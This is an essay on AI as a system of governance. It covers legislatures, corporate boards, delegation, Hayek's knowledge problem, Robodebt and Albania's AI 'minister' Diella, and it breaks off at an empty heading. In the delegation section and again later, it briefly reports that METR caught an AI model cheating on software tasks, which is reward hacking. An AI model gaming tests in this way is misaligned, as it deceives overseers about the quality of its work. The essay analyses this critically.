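# AI as a system of governance, and what it could change in legislatures and corporate boards

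## What legislatures and boards do, and the roles AI could take in them

Governance means making, applying and enforcing decisions that bind a group. States and companies both govern, and they usually leave their largest decisions to a legislature or a board of directors, a small body of people who meet, argue and vote. Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps these bodies with their paperwork. A few institutions have gone further, at least in name. In 2025, Albania gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave one called SKAI a vote on its board. Whether AI could itself govern, and what would then remain of a body such as the US Congress, depends first on what these bodies are for.

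### What a legislature does

The shortest common list of a legislature's functions is lawmaking, oversight and representation, as given by AGORA, an online portal on parliamentary development. Almost all parliaments review draft laws and can recommend changes, according to AGORA, but some leave nearly all the drafting to the government. Oversight means checking that the executive (the ministers and agencies that carry out the law) does what the law requires. Representation means bringing constituents' views into the debate and answering to constituents throughout the term as well as on election day.

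Control of money is formally part of lawmaking, since the annual budget is a law, but it deserves separate treatment because having to ask for money every year also makes a government explain its actions regularly.

Scholars often work with a longer list. Coghill (2017), who drew on interviews with 155 people in 15 national assemblies, used seven functions: representation, legislation, deliberation, scrutiny, budget setting, making and breaking governments, and the redress of grievances. Interviewees differed widely in how they understood these functions, in some cases because the English words do not translate cleanly. In deliberation, members give reasons before a vote and may change their minds or strike bargains. It is the easiest function to overlook because it produces nothing except a transcript.

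The US Congress does most of this, although it cannot remove a president by a vote of no confidence, as a parliament can remove a prime minister. *Roles and Duties of a Member of Congress* (Petersen 2022), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, finds almost no formal job description for members. The Constitution sets requirements of age, citizenship and residence but lists no duties. House and Senate rules oblige members to be present and to vote. By custom, members also take part in committee hearings, propose amendments, question officials and help constituents who have problems with federal agencies. The House relaxed the duty to be present in 2020, when it began letting members vote by proxy during the pandemic. The rules therefore require members to do only a small part of their work in person, and other people or machines could do a large part of it.

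### What a board does

A company's board supervises the people who run the company and answers to the people who own it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes the board's job in its principles of corporate governance. A board guides strategy, reviews the annual budget, and oversees large investments and the purchase or sale of businesses. It selects, monitors and, when necessary, replaces the chief executive. It is also responsible for the integrity of the accounts, for handling risk and for policing conflicts of interest. Some countries have a single board on which executives and outsiders can sit together. Others split the work between a supervisory board of non-executives and a management board of executives.

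Directors' fiduciary duty to the company has two parts. The duty of care requires them to act in good faith, diligently and with full information. They owe the duty of loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, even if one large shareholder put them on the board. The OECD principles would protect directors from lawsuits over decisions that turn out badly, provided they made them diligently and without a conflict of interest. The principles also touch on machine advice, saying that directors should know the possible shortcomings of complex risk models their company relies on.

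Legislators speak for districts or parties and may openly favour them, but under the OECD's principles a board should not act as "an assembly of individual representatives". A system that imitated the opinions of one group of voters would therefore have an obvious use in a legislature but a doubtful one in a boardroom. A board's stated objective, the long-term success of the company, is a less definite target for a machine to optimise than it first appears, because the same principles expect boards to deal fairly with workers, creditors, customers, suppliers and affected communities, whose interests often conflict.

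### Delegation and its basic problem

Legislatures and boards both depend on delegation, in which someone with the authority to make a decision hands it to someone or something that acts for them. Voters delegate to legislators, and legislators to staff and agencies. Shareholders delegate to directors, and directors to managers. In Congress, as Petersen describes it, members set broad policy, and staff in their offices and on committees carry it out. Members have to delegate because they don't have time to read every letter and every clause themselves.

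A delegate usually knows more about the matter than the person it acts for, and it may have different aims. Together, these conditions let the delegate pursue its own aims unnoticed. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, where the principal is the person who delegates. Either condition alone would do limited harm, because a better-informed delegate that shares the principal's aims is useful, and one with different aims is easy to correct when the principal knows as much as it does.

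Non-executive directors typically lack managers' access to information, and managers' interests may differ from shareholders' over executive pay, succession or takeover defences. The OECD principles deal with both problems. The usual remedies are directors who are independent of management, an internal auditor with direct access to the board, an outside audit, and the power to dismiss managers. Each either narrows the gap in knowledge or makes it riskier for managers to exploit.

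An AI delegate fits this pattern, except that it need not want anything in the human sense. The problem arises when the measure its developers trained it to satisfy differs from what the principal cares about. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, detected cheating on its software tasks more often in one OpenAI model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

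Second, a council that delegates to an AI also delegates, in part, to the supplier, who built the system and can usually change it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, make a similar point about legislative offices. Two offices could use identical software with different results. An office that uses AI mainly to put the wishes of party leaders or powerful interest groups into legal language cedes its own power to them, while one that uses it to develop and argue for its own member's positions gains some power.

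### Language models, agents and their abilities in late 2026

Most of these systems are built on large language models. Developers first train such a model on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, so the same model can summarise a bill, compare two contracts or write a speech. On its own, the model only produces output for somebody to read, whereas an AI agent can also act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. For example, a model is an agent when it can use a web browser, a spreadsheet and a payments system to work through a task in many steps.

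Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. Agency is the capacity to carry out an intended action, and it grows with the tools an agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without a user. Designers could let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised for weeks, and require one with wide powers to ask before every step. Feng and colleagues conclude that designers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that greater capability does not automatically bring more of it.

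AI capability varies greatly with the kind of work. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google completed its Gemini 4 range and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, including public spending records, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In October, agents working unaided succeeded on 46% of OpenAI's in-house research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

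AI models do worse at work that calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

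Sources disagree about how soon this gap will close. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with wide uncertainty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts imply. AI's weakness on tasks that can't be checked automatically matters a good deal for governing, which involves questions such as whether a town should prefer a road to a library.

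### Five roles and one town budget

Scales of machine authority are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely through the levels of driving automation. The closest parallel for AI agents is a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues. Its levels are named after the human user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, where the agent has the most authority, observer.

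Those levels measure how much a person takes part in a task, not how much authority the AI has. An AI that votes twice a year may have far more authority than one that reads documents all night without supervision. From least to most authority, an AI in a governing body could be a tool, an adviser, a delegate with limited power, an office-holder, or a system that runs the institution.

A hypothetical town's nine-member council has $40 million to spend next year and requests totaling $42 million. The library wants longer hours, the roads department wants to resurface the main street, and the fire service needs a new engine.

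As a tool, the AI does what the finance staff tell it. It adds up the requests, finds last year's figures and turns the treasurer's notes into readable prose. The staff can correct or discard its output, and the treasurer and the council both see the result before it has any effect. A wrong total may still go unnoticed, as it may with a spreadsheet.

An AI adviser recommends a course of action. The treasurer now asks the system how to close the $2 million gap, and it proposes postponing the resurfacing, keeping the library's hours and leasing the engine. The council can vote for something else, so its legal power is unchanged. But the system has chosen which options the nine part-time councillors see, and they may have one evening to read two hundred pages. If they lack the time or knowledge to refuse, their vote is only nominal approval. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about agents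 that pause to ask for permission, because a user who has stopped paying attention will approve the request without checking it.

The council could go further and let the system take some decisions alone. For example, when it passes the budget, it could authorise the AI to move up to $50,000 at a time between departments during the year, and $500,000 in all, without asking. If snow clearing runs over its allowance in February, the system takes the money from the parks. The council can afterwards reverse the transfer, lower the limits or end the arrangement, but it cannot recover what has already gone to the snow contractor. The wording of the limits also matters a great deal, because ten transfers of $50,000, each within the rules, could close a branch library that the council never voted to close.

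An office-holder's powers come from the law, not from colleagues' permission. Suppose the town's charter gave the AI one of the nine seats. The other eight members could outvote it, but they could not cancel or direct its vote, and if they split four to four on the budget, its vote would decide the result. They could remove it only through the charter's procedure for removing a member. The supplier might be able to change how the system votes with a software update, a kind of control that nobody has over a human councillor.

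In the last role, the system runs the town's finances. It sets the tax rate, divides the money, makes the payments and revises the plan each week as receipts come in. The council may still meet and receive reports, but no one can overrule a decision through the town's ordinary procedures. The state legislature could rewrite the charter, perhaps because voters demanded it, or someone with access could turn the system off. Feng and colleagues describe the same position at their highest level, where the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. An off-switch is much cruder than a veto, because using it to save the library would also stop the payroll and the fire service's fuel payments, unless the town had kept people who could still run a budget by hand.

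Most AI systems in use today fill the lower roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. But Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced systems now act as centres of power in their own right, not just as instruments, because they screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with little human involvement. They are describing what these systems do and leave aside whether an AI could be a person.

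Their examples support a weaker claim. A bank that lets software decide on loans can take that power back, so the software is a delegate, though a powerful one if many banks use the same product. The examples better fit Schneier and Sanders's judgment in December 2025 that people were already governed with AI but would not soon be fully governed by it. The boundary between adviser and delegate is the hardest to watch, because a council can cross it without a resolution, by approving recommendations it no longer reads.

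## How AI could coordinate people as markets, bureaucracies and elections do

AI might come to govern without taking over any office, by changing how millions of people coordinate. Markets already govern in this looser sense. In most countries no official sets the price of bread, yet that price affects how much flour bakers buy and what families eat.

### Prices, categories and votes as summaries

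The political scientist Henry Farrell has worked out this possibility in most detail, in *AI as Governance* (2025). He uses "governance" to mean any large-scale system that processes information so that a complex society can coordinate, not only systems that make binding decisions. Such a system turns information too complicated for anyone to use directly into a simpler representation, which people then rely on to coordinate. The representation is always lossy, meaning that it leaves out detail nobody can recover from it.

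A market condenses what producers and buyers know about making and using goods into a price. When flour costs a fifth more, a baker doesn't need to know whether a drought or a port strike caused the increase. A bureaucracy sorts people and things into categories, such as "self-employed" or "disabled", so that officials can apply one rule to many cases. A democracy turns what citizens know and want into election results, surveys and other representations of the public, which steer policy. Farrell considers all three highly imperfect but indispensable. They also depend on one another, since markets need courts and elected governments need officials.

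A summary can cost people money by leaving out details. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi retell a case from nineteenth-century Chicago, where the trade sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Honest traders benefited, but the owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain into poor until the mixture only just qualified for the better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the grading looked like a technical matter.

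Farrell first describes AI as a technology that changes markets, bureaucracies and elections, because all three depend on classification and AI classifies automatically and at enormous scale. YouTube can guess what each user wants to watch and revise the guess based on what the user does, with no person involved. Amazon has used AI to hire and fire delivery drivers. According to one of the engineers, executives knew it would make mistakes and discussed only how many they would accept. An earlier Amazon system for sorting job applications learned from past hiring to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", which turned an informal bias into a criterion. In these cases, AI has left the market and the firm in place but changed how they sort people and made the sorting harder to see.

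AI could also be a form of governance in its own right. A large language model summarizes a vast body of writing, as a price summarizes facts about production. Users can then manipulate the summary, for example by asking for the plot of *Hamlet* in the style of a chemistry textbook. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter as dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. If enough people write and argue from the same summary, it begins to coordinate them.

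Farrell is tentative about this, and his comparison of the four systems has a question mark in the column for large models. The last step is doubtful because a model's answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas a sale transfers property and an election installs a government. So the second heading describes a kind of influence, which becomes governing only where an institution attaches consequences to the model's output. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, goes much further. Farrell and Shalizi note with disapproval that he reportedly expects "AI as governments" and not merely AI in government.

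### One flat and three applicants

Suppose a town owns one vacant two-bedroom flat and three people want it. Ana, a nurse, commutes seventy minutes to the hospital and could pay $1,900 a month. Ben could pay $900 and shares one room of his sister's home with his two children. Carla is 71, could pay $1,100 and can no longer manage the stairs to her current flat. The neighbour who cooks for her lives next door to the vacant flat.

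In an auction, Ana gets the flat. Her bid shows how much she would give up for it, which is hard to fake because she has to pay that amount. The auction doesn't distinguish between wanting a flat badly and being able to afford it, so Ben might outbid her if he earned her salary. But nobody has to describe their troubles to a stranger, and builders can see from high rents where to build.

A points system might award 10 points for each child, 20 for overcrowding, 15 for a doctor's certificate and one for each year on the waiting list. Ben has waited two years and scores 42. Carla has waited six and scores 21 with a certificate or 6 without. Ana applied last year and scores 1, so Ben gets the flat. Anyone can check the addition, and Carla can appeal if the office ignored her certificate. But the form has no box for the helpful neighbour, or for Ben's sister moving abroad next month and leaving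 him her home.

If residents vote on the three applicants, Carla probably wins, because she has lived in the town for forty years and people know her. The ballot records whom each resident prefers but not how strongly, so 200 people who mildly favour Carla outweigh 150 who think Ben's case is desperate. Outsiders who would like to move to the town have no vote. It would be more sensible for residents to vote on the rule, such as whether children should count for more than years of residence, and leave the cases to officials.

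A vote on the rule also temporarily settles a dispute between people who will continue to disagree. Farrell complains that enthusiasts for AI-assisted democracy overrate its capacity to generate knowledge and understate the political struggle. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) similarly find that research on improving democracy with AI relies on strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works.

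A language model could instead read a page from each applicant and rank them. Its main attraction is that it can take account of the stairs, the neighbour and the sister's plans. It is harder to list what it discards. It can't consider what applicants leave out, from shame or because they didn't know it mattered. A fluent letter may rank higher than a clumsy one, and once people learn which phrases work, they will use them, probably with a chatbot's help.

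Statistical models also put unusual applicants at risk, because they do best on the kinds of case that are common in their training data and may give no sign that a case is unlike anything in it. Farrell and Shalizi quote a comparison by the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, in which an official uses an odd case to refine her understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, possibly with misplaced confidence.

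The model also can't determine from the letters whether safe stairs matter more than a child's bedroom. The council can write its priorities into the instructions, which recreates the points system in less precise words, or it can leave the weighing to the model, where it is often impractical to trace how a single decision was made. The council could instead combine the methods: residents would vote on the priorities, the model would extract facts from the letters, the facts would be scored on a published scale, and a caseworker would hear appeals. This would lose less than any of the methods alone, but it would cost more to run.

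### Hayek's argument and what AI does to it

In the example, the model has an advantage because it can use what applicants know about their own lives. Economists have argued for a century about whether any central body could do this for a whole society. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally because, without private ownership of factories and machines, there would be no market in them and so no prices for comparing production plans. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error and revise them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared, as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts.

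In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek moved the dispute from calculation to knowledge. No one person ever has all the facts a planner needs. These facts concern "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty lorry or a shop's surplus stock, and they may change before a report reaches the planner. Many are also tacit, so people can act on them but can't put them into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses that for Hayek this limit came from the nature of knowledge itself, so more efficient planners would not remove it. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the people on the spot, who can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices.

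Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens this case in two ways. It turns tacit skill into something a company can copy, for example when a model learns skilled workers' rules of thumb from transcripts of their work. It also increases how much a central office can process. Their formal model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, who might run the cafés of a chain. As long as the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, the chain does better if they own the cafés. Once it can, central ownership is sure to do better, provided the managers are alike, whenever

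λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, α is the share of that value the manager could produce without headquarters, and *K* is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can handle. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 to meet the condition if headquarters can handle ten cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the threshold drops to about 1.2. Centralising may pay even below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

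Their evidence comes largely from retail chains. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each branch when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers used sales data from every store to decide what each one would stock. Both cases predate language models, so they show that ordinary computing can centralise a firm. A whole economy is harder to centralise, because Walmart relies on prices from markets outside the firm to compare its suppliers' offers. A planner who had replaced those markets would have no such prices, so these cases don't refute Mises's original point.

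Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, doubts that a model of the firm can support conclusions about Hayek and command economies. It also argues that AI could decentralise. Headquarters often holds tacit knowledge about marketing or managing supplies, and an AI that gave this knowledge to a café owner would let her do without the franchise. On this view, the effect of AI depends on whose knowledge it copies and how widely the technology spreads. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also spread headquarters' knowledge outwards, but expect it to centralise decisions where local ones depend heavily on one another.

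Part of Hayek's argument would hold even if knowledge could be copied perfectly, because some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to act. A tenant may not know what she would pay for a quiet street until she has to choose between two leases. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* acknowledges this limit in its simulation, which compares the procedures of different institutions but does not yet give them a common discovery problem to solve.

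Farrell and Shalizi take a position between the two camps. They agree that AI eases Hayek's problem considerably, because once an organisation's files are machine-readable, a language model can connect paperwork from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida. But each file is already somebody's summary, and the model summarises it again. They also argue that more information cannot settle a choice between competing aims. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no amount of data could have determined how much of one to give up for the other. AI therefore solves Hayek's problem fairly well for storing and processing knowledge and partly for tacit skill, but hardly at all for discovery, and it does not settle which aims to choose.

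### What people hide from a ruler

Hayek's problem arises even when everyone is honest. A ruler who punishes criticism has a worse problem, because his subjects hide what he most needs to know. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem. People censor themselves, so the state trains its AI on text with few examples of the dissent the AI is supposed to detect.

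Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people reveal what they really think. Adding data did not easily fix the problem, but the existence of the free world could help. An autocrat may therefore be able to use writing from open societies to make up for what his own subjects won't write.

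AI can still be useful to him. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes systems that block sensitive content before it spreads and carry out government directives faster, even as citizens switch to coded language. The data problem seems to hinder routine suppression of known topics less than it hinders predicting unrest.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that any system for predicting who is plotting against a government needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. In a city of one million people with 100 plotters, a system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 90 plotters. It would also accuse about 10,000 innocent people, whose families would then have a grievance. A higher threshold would spare most of those innocent people but miss more of the plotters.

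Officials hide things as well. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death. If ministers today judged their subordinates by a language model's reports, the subordinates would learn to tailor their writing to the model. Housing applicants in a democracy would do the same on a smaller scale, but authoritarian regimes have far fewer channels of open criticism through which anyone could correct the error, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023).

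### Rules without an office

Companies that offer AI assistants to the public have to decide how the assistants will behave, and some publish their rules. Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution and published a new one in January 2026. The developer uses the document's principles in training, and the model's answers then tend to follow them, so the document affects users even though it has no legal force over them. Companies can also steer a model through hidden prompts, which are standing instructions that users don't see. Farrell and Shalizi observe that a company can update these prompts quickly, whereas it retrains its largest models only at long intervals.

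An AI assistant's defaults, meaning what it does when the user hasn't asked for anything special, can change what large numbers of people do. Suppose a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit asks an assistant for help. By default it might suggest a polite letter or the small claims court. Both answers are reasonable, and she can ignore either. But if a million tenants ask in a year and one in ten follows the default suggestion, it moves 100,000 disputes into or out of court without any legislature having debated it. A refusal to draft the claim affects the tenant more directly, because she must then write it herself or look for help elsewhere, and she may have nobody to appeal to.

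Private rule-making on this scale began with the social media platforms. They sort users into categories that can change without notice, according to Farrell, and only people with internal access can see the categories directly. When an AI company publishes a constitution for its model, critics can compare the text with the model's behavior, which is an improvement. The company can still rewrite the constitution without asking anyone, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek, for example, trained it to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, with results that Farrell and Shalizi describe as spotty.

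If governing means binding people, an AI assistant's defaults don't govern anyone who can switch to a rival product. They can bind employees when an institution adopts the assistant for its staff. Farrell and Shalizi report that a senior Pentagon official wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy. An employee who disagreed with the agent might then have to justify herself to her superiors, and the agent's interpretation of the strategy would in practice become the official one.

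Farrell and Shalizi think language models suit this work. A model could explain in detail how China's "dual circulation" economic policy applies to makers of ball bearings, even if no senior official had written guidance on them. It could also give two officials contradictory answers because they worded the question differently. John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for rule in which algorithms structure or make public decisions. The term fits the Pentagon's case better than the tenant's.

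### Social technology or societal actor

Farrell and Shalizi class large models as social technologies, which, like markets and bureaucracies, reorganise relations among people. They call it a category error to think of these models as self-motivated agents in the making. A chatbot's answers depend on the people who wrote its training text and the company that decided how to use that text. People have long talked about nations and markets as if they had wills of their own, and they can easily make the same mistake with a machine that answers in the first person. The mistake also distracts them from asking who chose the model's categories and who profits from them.

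Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see some AI systems as centres of power and want to treat them as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They reason that states and companies count as actors because of their position and effects, not because they have human qualities. They ask how much economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical power each of the four holds. They also object that existing law borrows its categories from products, platforms and infrastructure. Regulators who think in those terms tend to intervene after designers have made the important choices.

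The two camps largely agree about what the systems are, and neither treats them as persons. However, Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day perceive a changing world, act on it and form new goals. In March 2025 they judged all existing systems very far from humans in these abilities. That judgment needs some revision now that AI agents complete some several-hour research tasks unaided. But working longer unaided, or cheating on tests as METR observed, does not give a system power that its owner cannot take back.

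The label matters most for responsibility. If a model wrongly ranks Carla last, then under the social-technology view the council that bought the model and the supplier that trained it are responsible. The actor view could add useful limits on what such a system may decide, much as company law limits what a firm may do. But a firm has assets with which to pay damages and directors whom its owners can dismiss. A language model has neither, so calling it an actor may simply give the council and the supplier something else to blame. The actor view would be stronger if AI replaced the people institutions depend on and humans lost influence over those institutions as a result, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Carla could still complain to the council, but nobody there might know how to allocate a flat without the model.

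## AI in ministries and agencies

Government departments were automating decisions like the one about Carla's flat long before language models existed. Tax offices, benefit agencies and traffic authorities have used software to apply rules for decades. The effect of that automation on officials' judgment is a useful guide to newer claims that an AI is a minister, a rule-writer or a cabinet adviser.

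### How an automated decision works

Suppose a law gives a heating grant to anyone who lives alone on a low income. The agency encodes the rule, reads each case, issues a result and hears appeals. At every step, somebody has discretion to make choices that the law leaves open.

Programmers encode the law as conditions that a computer can test. "Low income" becomes a figure, and "lives alone" might become "no other adult registered at the address". The law doesn't mention registration, but a widow who lives alone now fails the test if her son works abroad and is still registered at her house. Whoever approves the specification makes this choice for all applicants at once, usually without publicity, whereas a caseworker would have made it one applicant at a time. When an agency uses a language model, as in the ranking of the three housing applicants, it leaves part of the choice to the model.

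The software then processes the case. Officials have already chosen which records it checks, how old they may be and what happens when they conflict. The rule for missing records matters most, because a gap can lead to a refusal, a payment or a phone call from staff.

When an agency uses AI to decide cases, it has to choose whether to send decision letters automatically or have an official approve them first. An official with 300 files a day will probably approve most of them with little or no review. The agency could send only the doubtful cases to staff, but someone would have to define which cases count as doubtful.

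On appeal, a human reviewer finally considers the widow's son abroad. The reviewer may have wide discretion, but that discretion helps only applicants who know they can appeal, understand what went wrong and are able to wait. Even if the widow wins, the agency may correct her grant without changing the code, so the next applicant in her position gets the same refusal.

In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how discretion had moved from the officials who met the public to the people who designed the computer systems. This shift has advantages, since a clerk's discretion leaves room for prejudice and bribes, and auditors can test a coded rule. But a designer's bad choice affects everyone whose case the system handles.

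### Robodebt

Australia ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme used simple division, not AI, to spread that income evenly across the period, then compared the average with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 in earnings across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. On those figures, the person was overpaid A$400 in each fortnight on benefits and owes 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, when they actually owe nothing because they had no earnings in those fortnights.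 Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped.

Each step made the error worse. The encoded rule replaced the legal test with an easier one, which assumed average earnings when the records didn't show what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Debt notices went out with little or no human checking, and recipients had to disprove them with payslips that could be years old. Some appealed and won, but the department neither challenged those tribunal decisions in court nor changed the scheme to match them.

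In November 2019, the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, with the government's consent. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

A language model that could read payslips might have assigned the income to the right fortnights, but it would not have removed the main cause. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a proper legal basis, and officials went ahead because they expected the scheme to save a lot of money.

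### Diella's promotion

Albania's Diella began as a chatbot. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems, put it on e-Albania, the government's online portal, around the start of 2024. Enio Kaso, the agency's head of AI, said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* that it first answered questions and from April 2025 could also issue documents, such as a marriage certificate with a digital seal. The software has little discretion here, because the certificate only reproduces what is in the register.

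By September 2025 the government had counted 972,000 interactions with the service and 36,000 sealed documents, according to Java News's *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Late in 2026 it claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents in a video message, which *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, relaying the New York Times, reports that the online service replaced a system in which people bribed officials for quick paperwork. Replacing that system may be Diella's most useful contribution against corruption so far. But about 95% of state services are now available only online, and *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes a pensioner who paid a private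 shop about $12 to print a free certificate.

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new cabinet. It would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). Rama argued that software would not be influenced by friendship or fear of reprisals, which matters in what he called a country of cousins. Corruption in procurement is also one of the main obstacles to Albania joining the European Union.

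The legal documents, however, gave the chatbot no powers. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama prime minister and made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", and the decree of 15 September on the cabinet repeated the arrangement. Diella was not on the list of ministers, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out.

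Three days later, Rama used part of his time in parliament to play a recorded speech by the avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The script had it say it was hurt by critics who called it unconstitutional, and promise to help people without replacing them. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction, because the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's programme.

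### What the Constitutional Court decided

The main objection was that a minister must be human. DW reads Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that are not in the constitution or the law.

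The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* gives two procedural grounds. The decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, so the court could not review them as it would a general rule. The deputies also lacked standing to bring a dispute between institutions, because they had not identified any of their own powers that the decrees infringed. The ruling therefore did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses.

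The judges left Rama's decrees in place but described Diella as an AI program without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. According to the judgment as quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it was neither a minister nor a ministry, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it.

The court also set conditions for using AI in public administration. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and the official remains responsible for what the tool does. Agencies need a clear legal basis and human oversight, and must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

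Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have decided the substance of the case because a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* reports that they did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had discussed questions nobody had put to it. The dissenters have the stronger argument about the title, because a government that tells its citizens they have an AI minister makes it harder for them to know whom to hold responsible.

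Rama had moved closer to this position before the ruling. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must have a human institution and a name behind it.

### The agency and the actor

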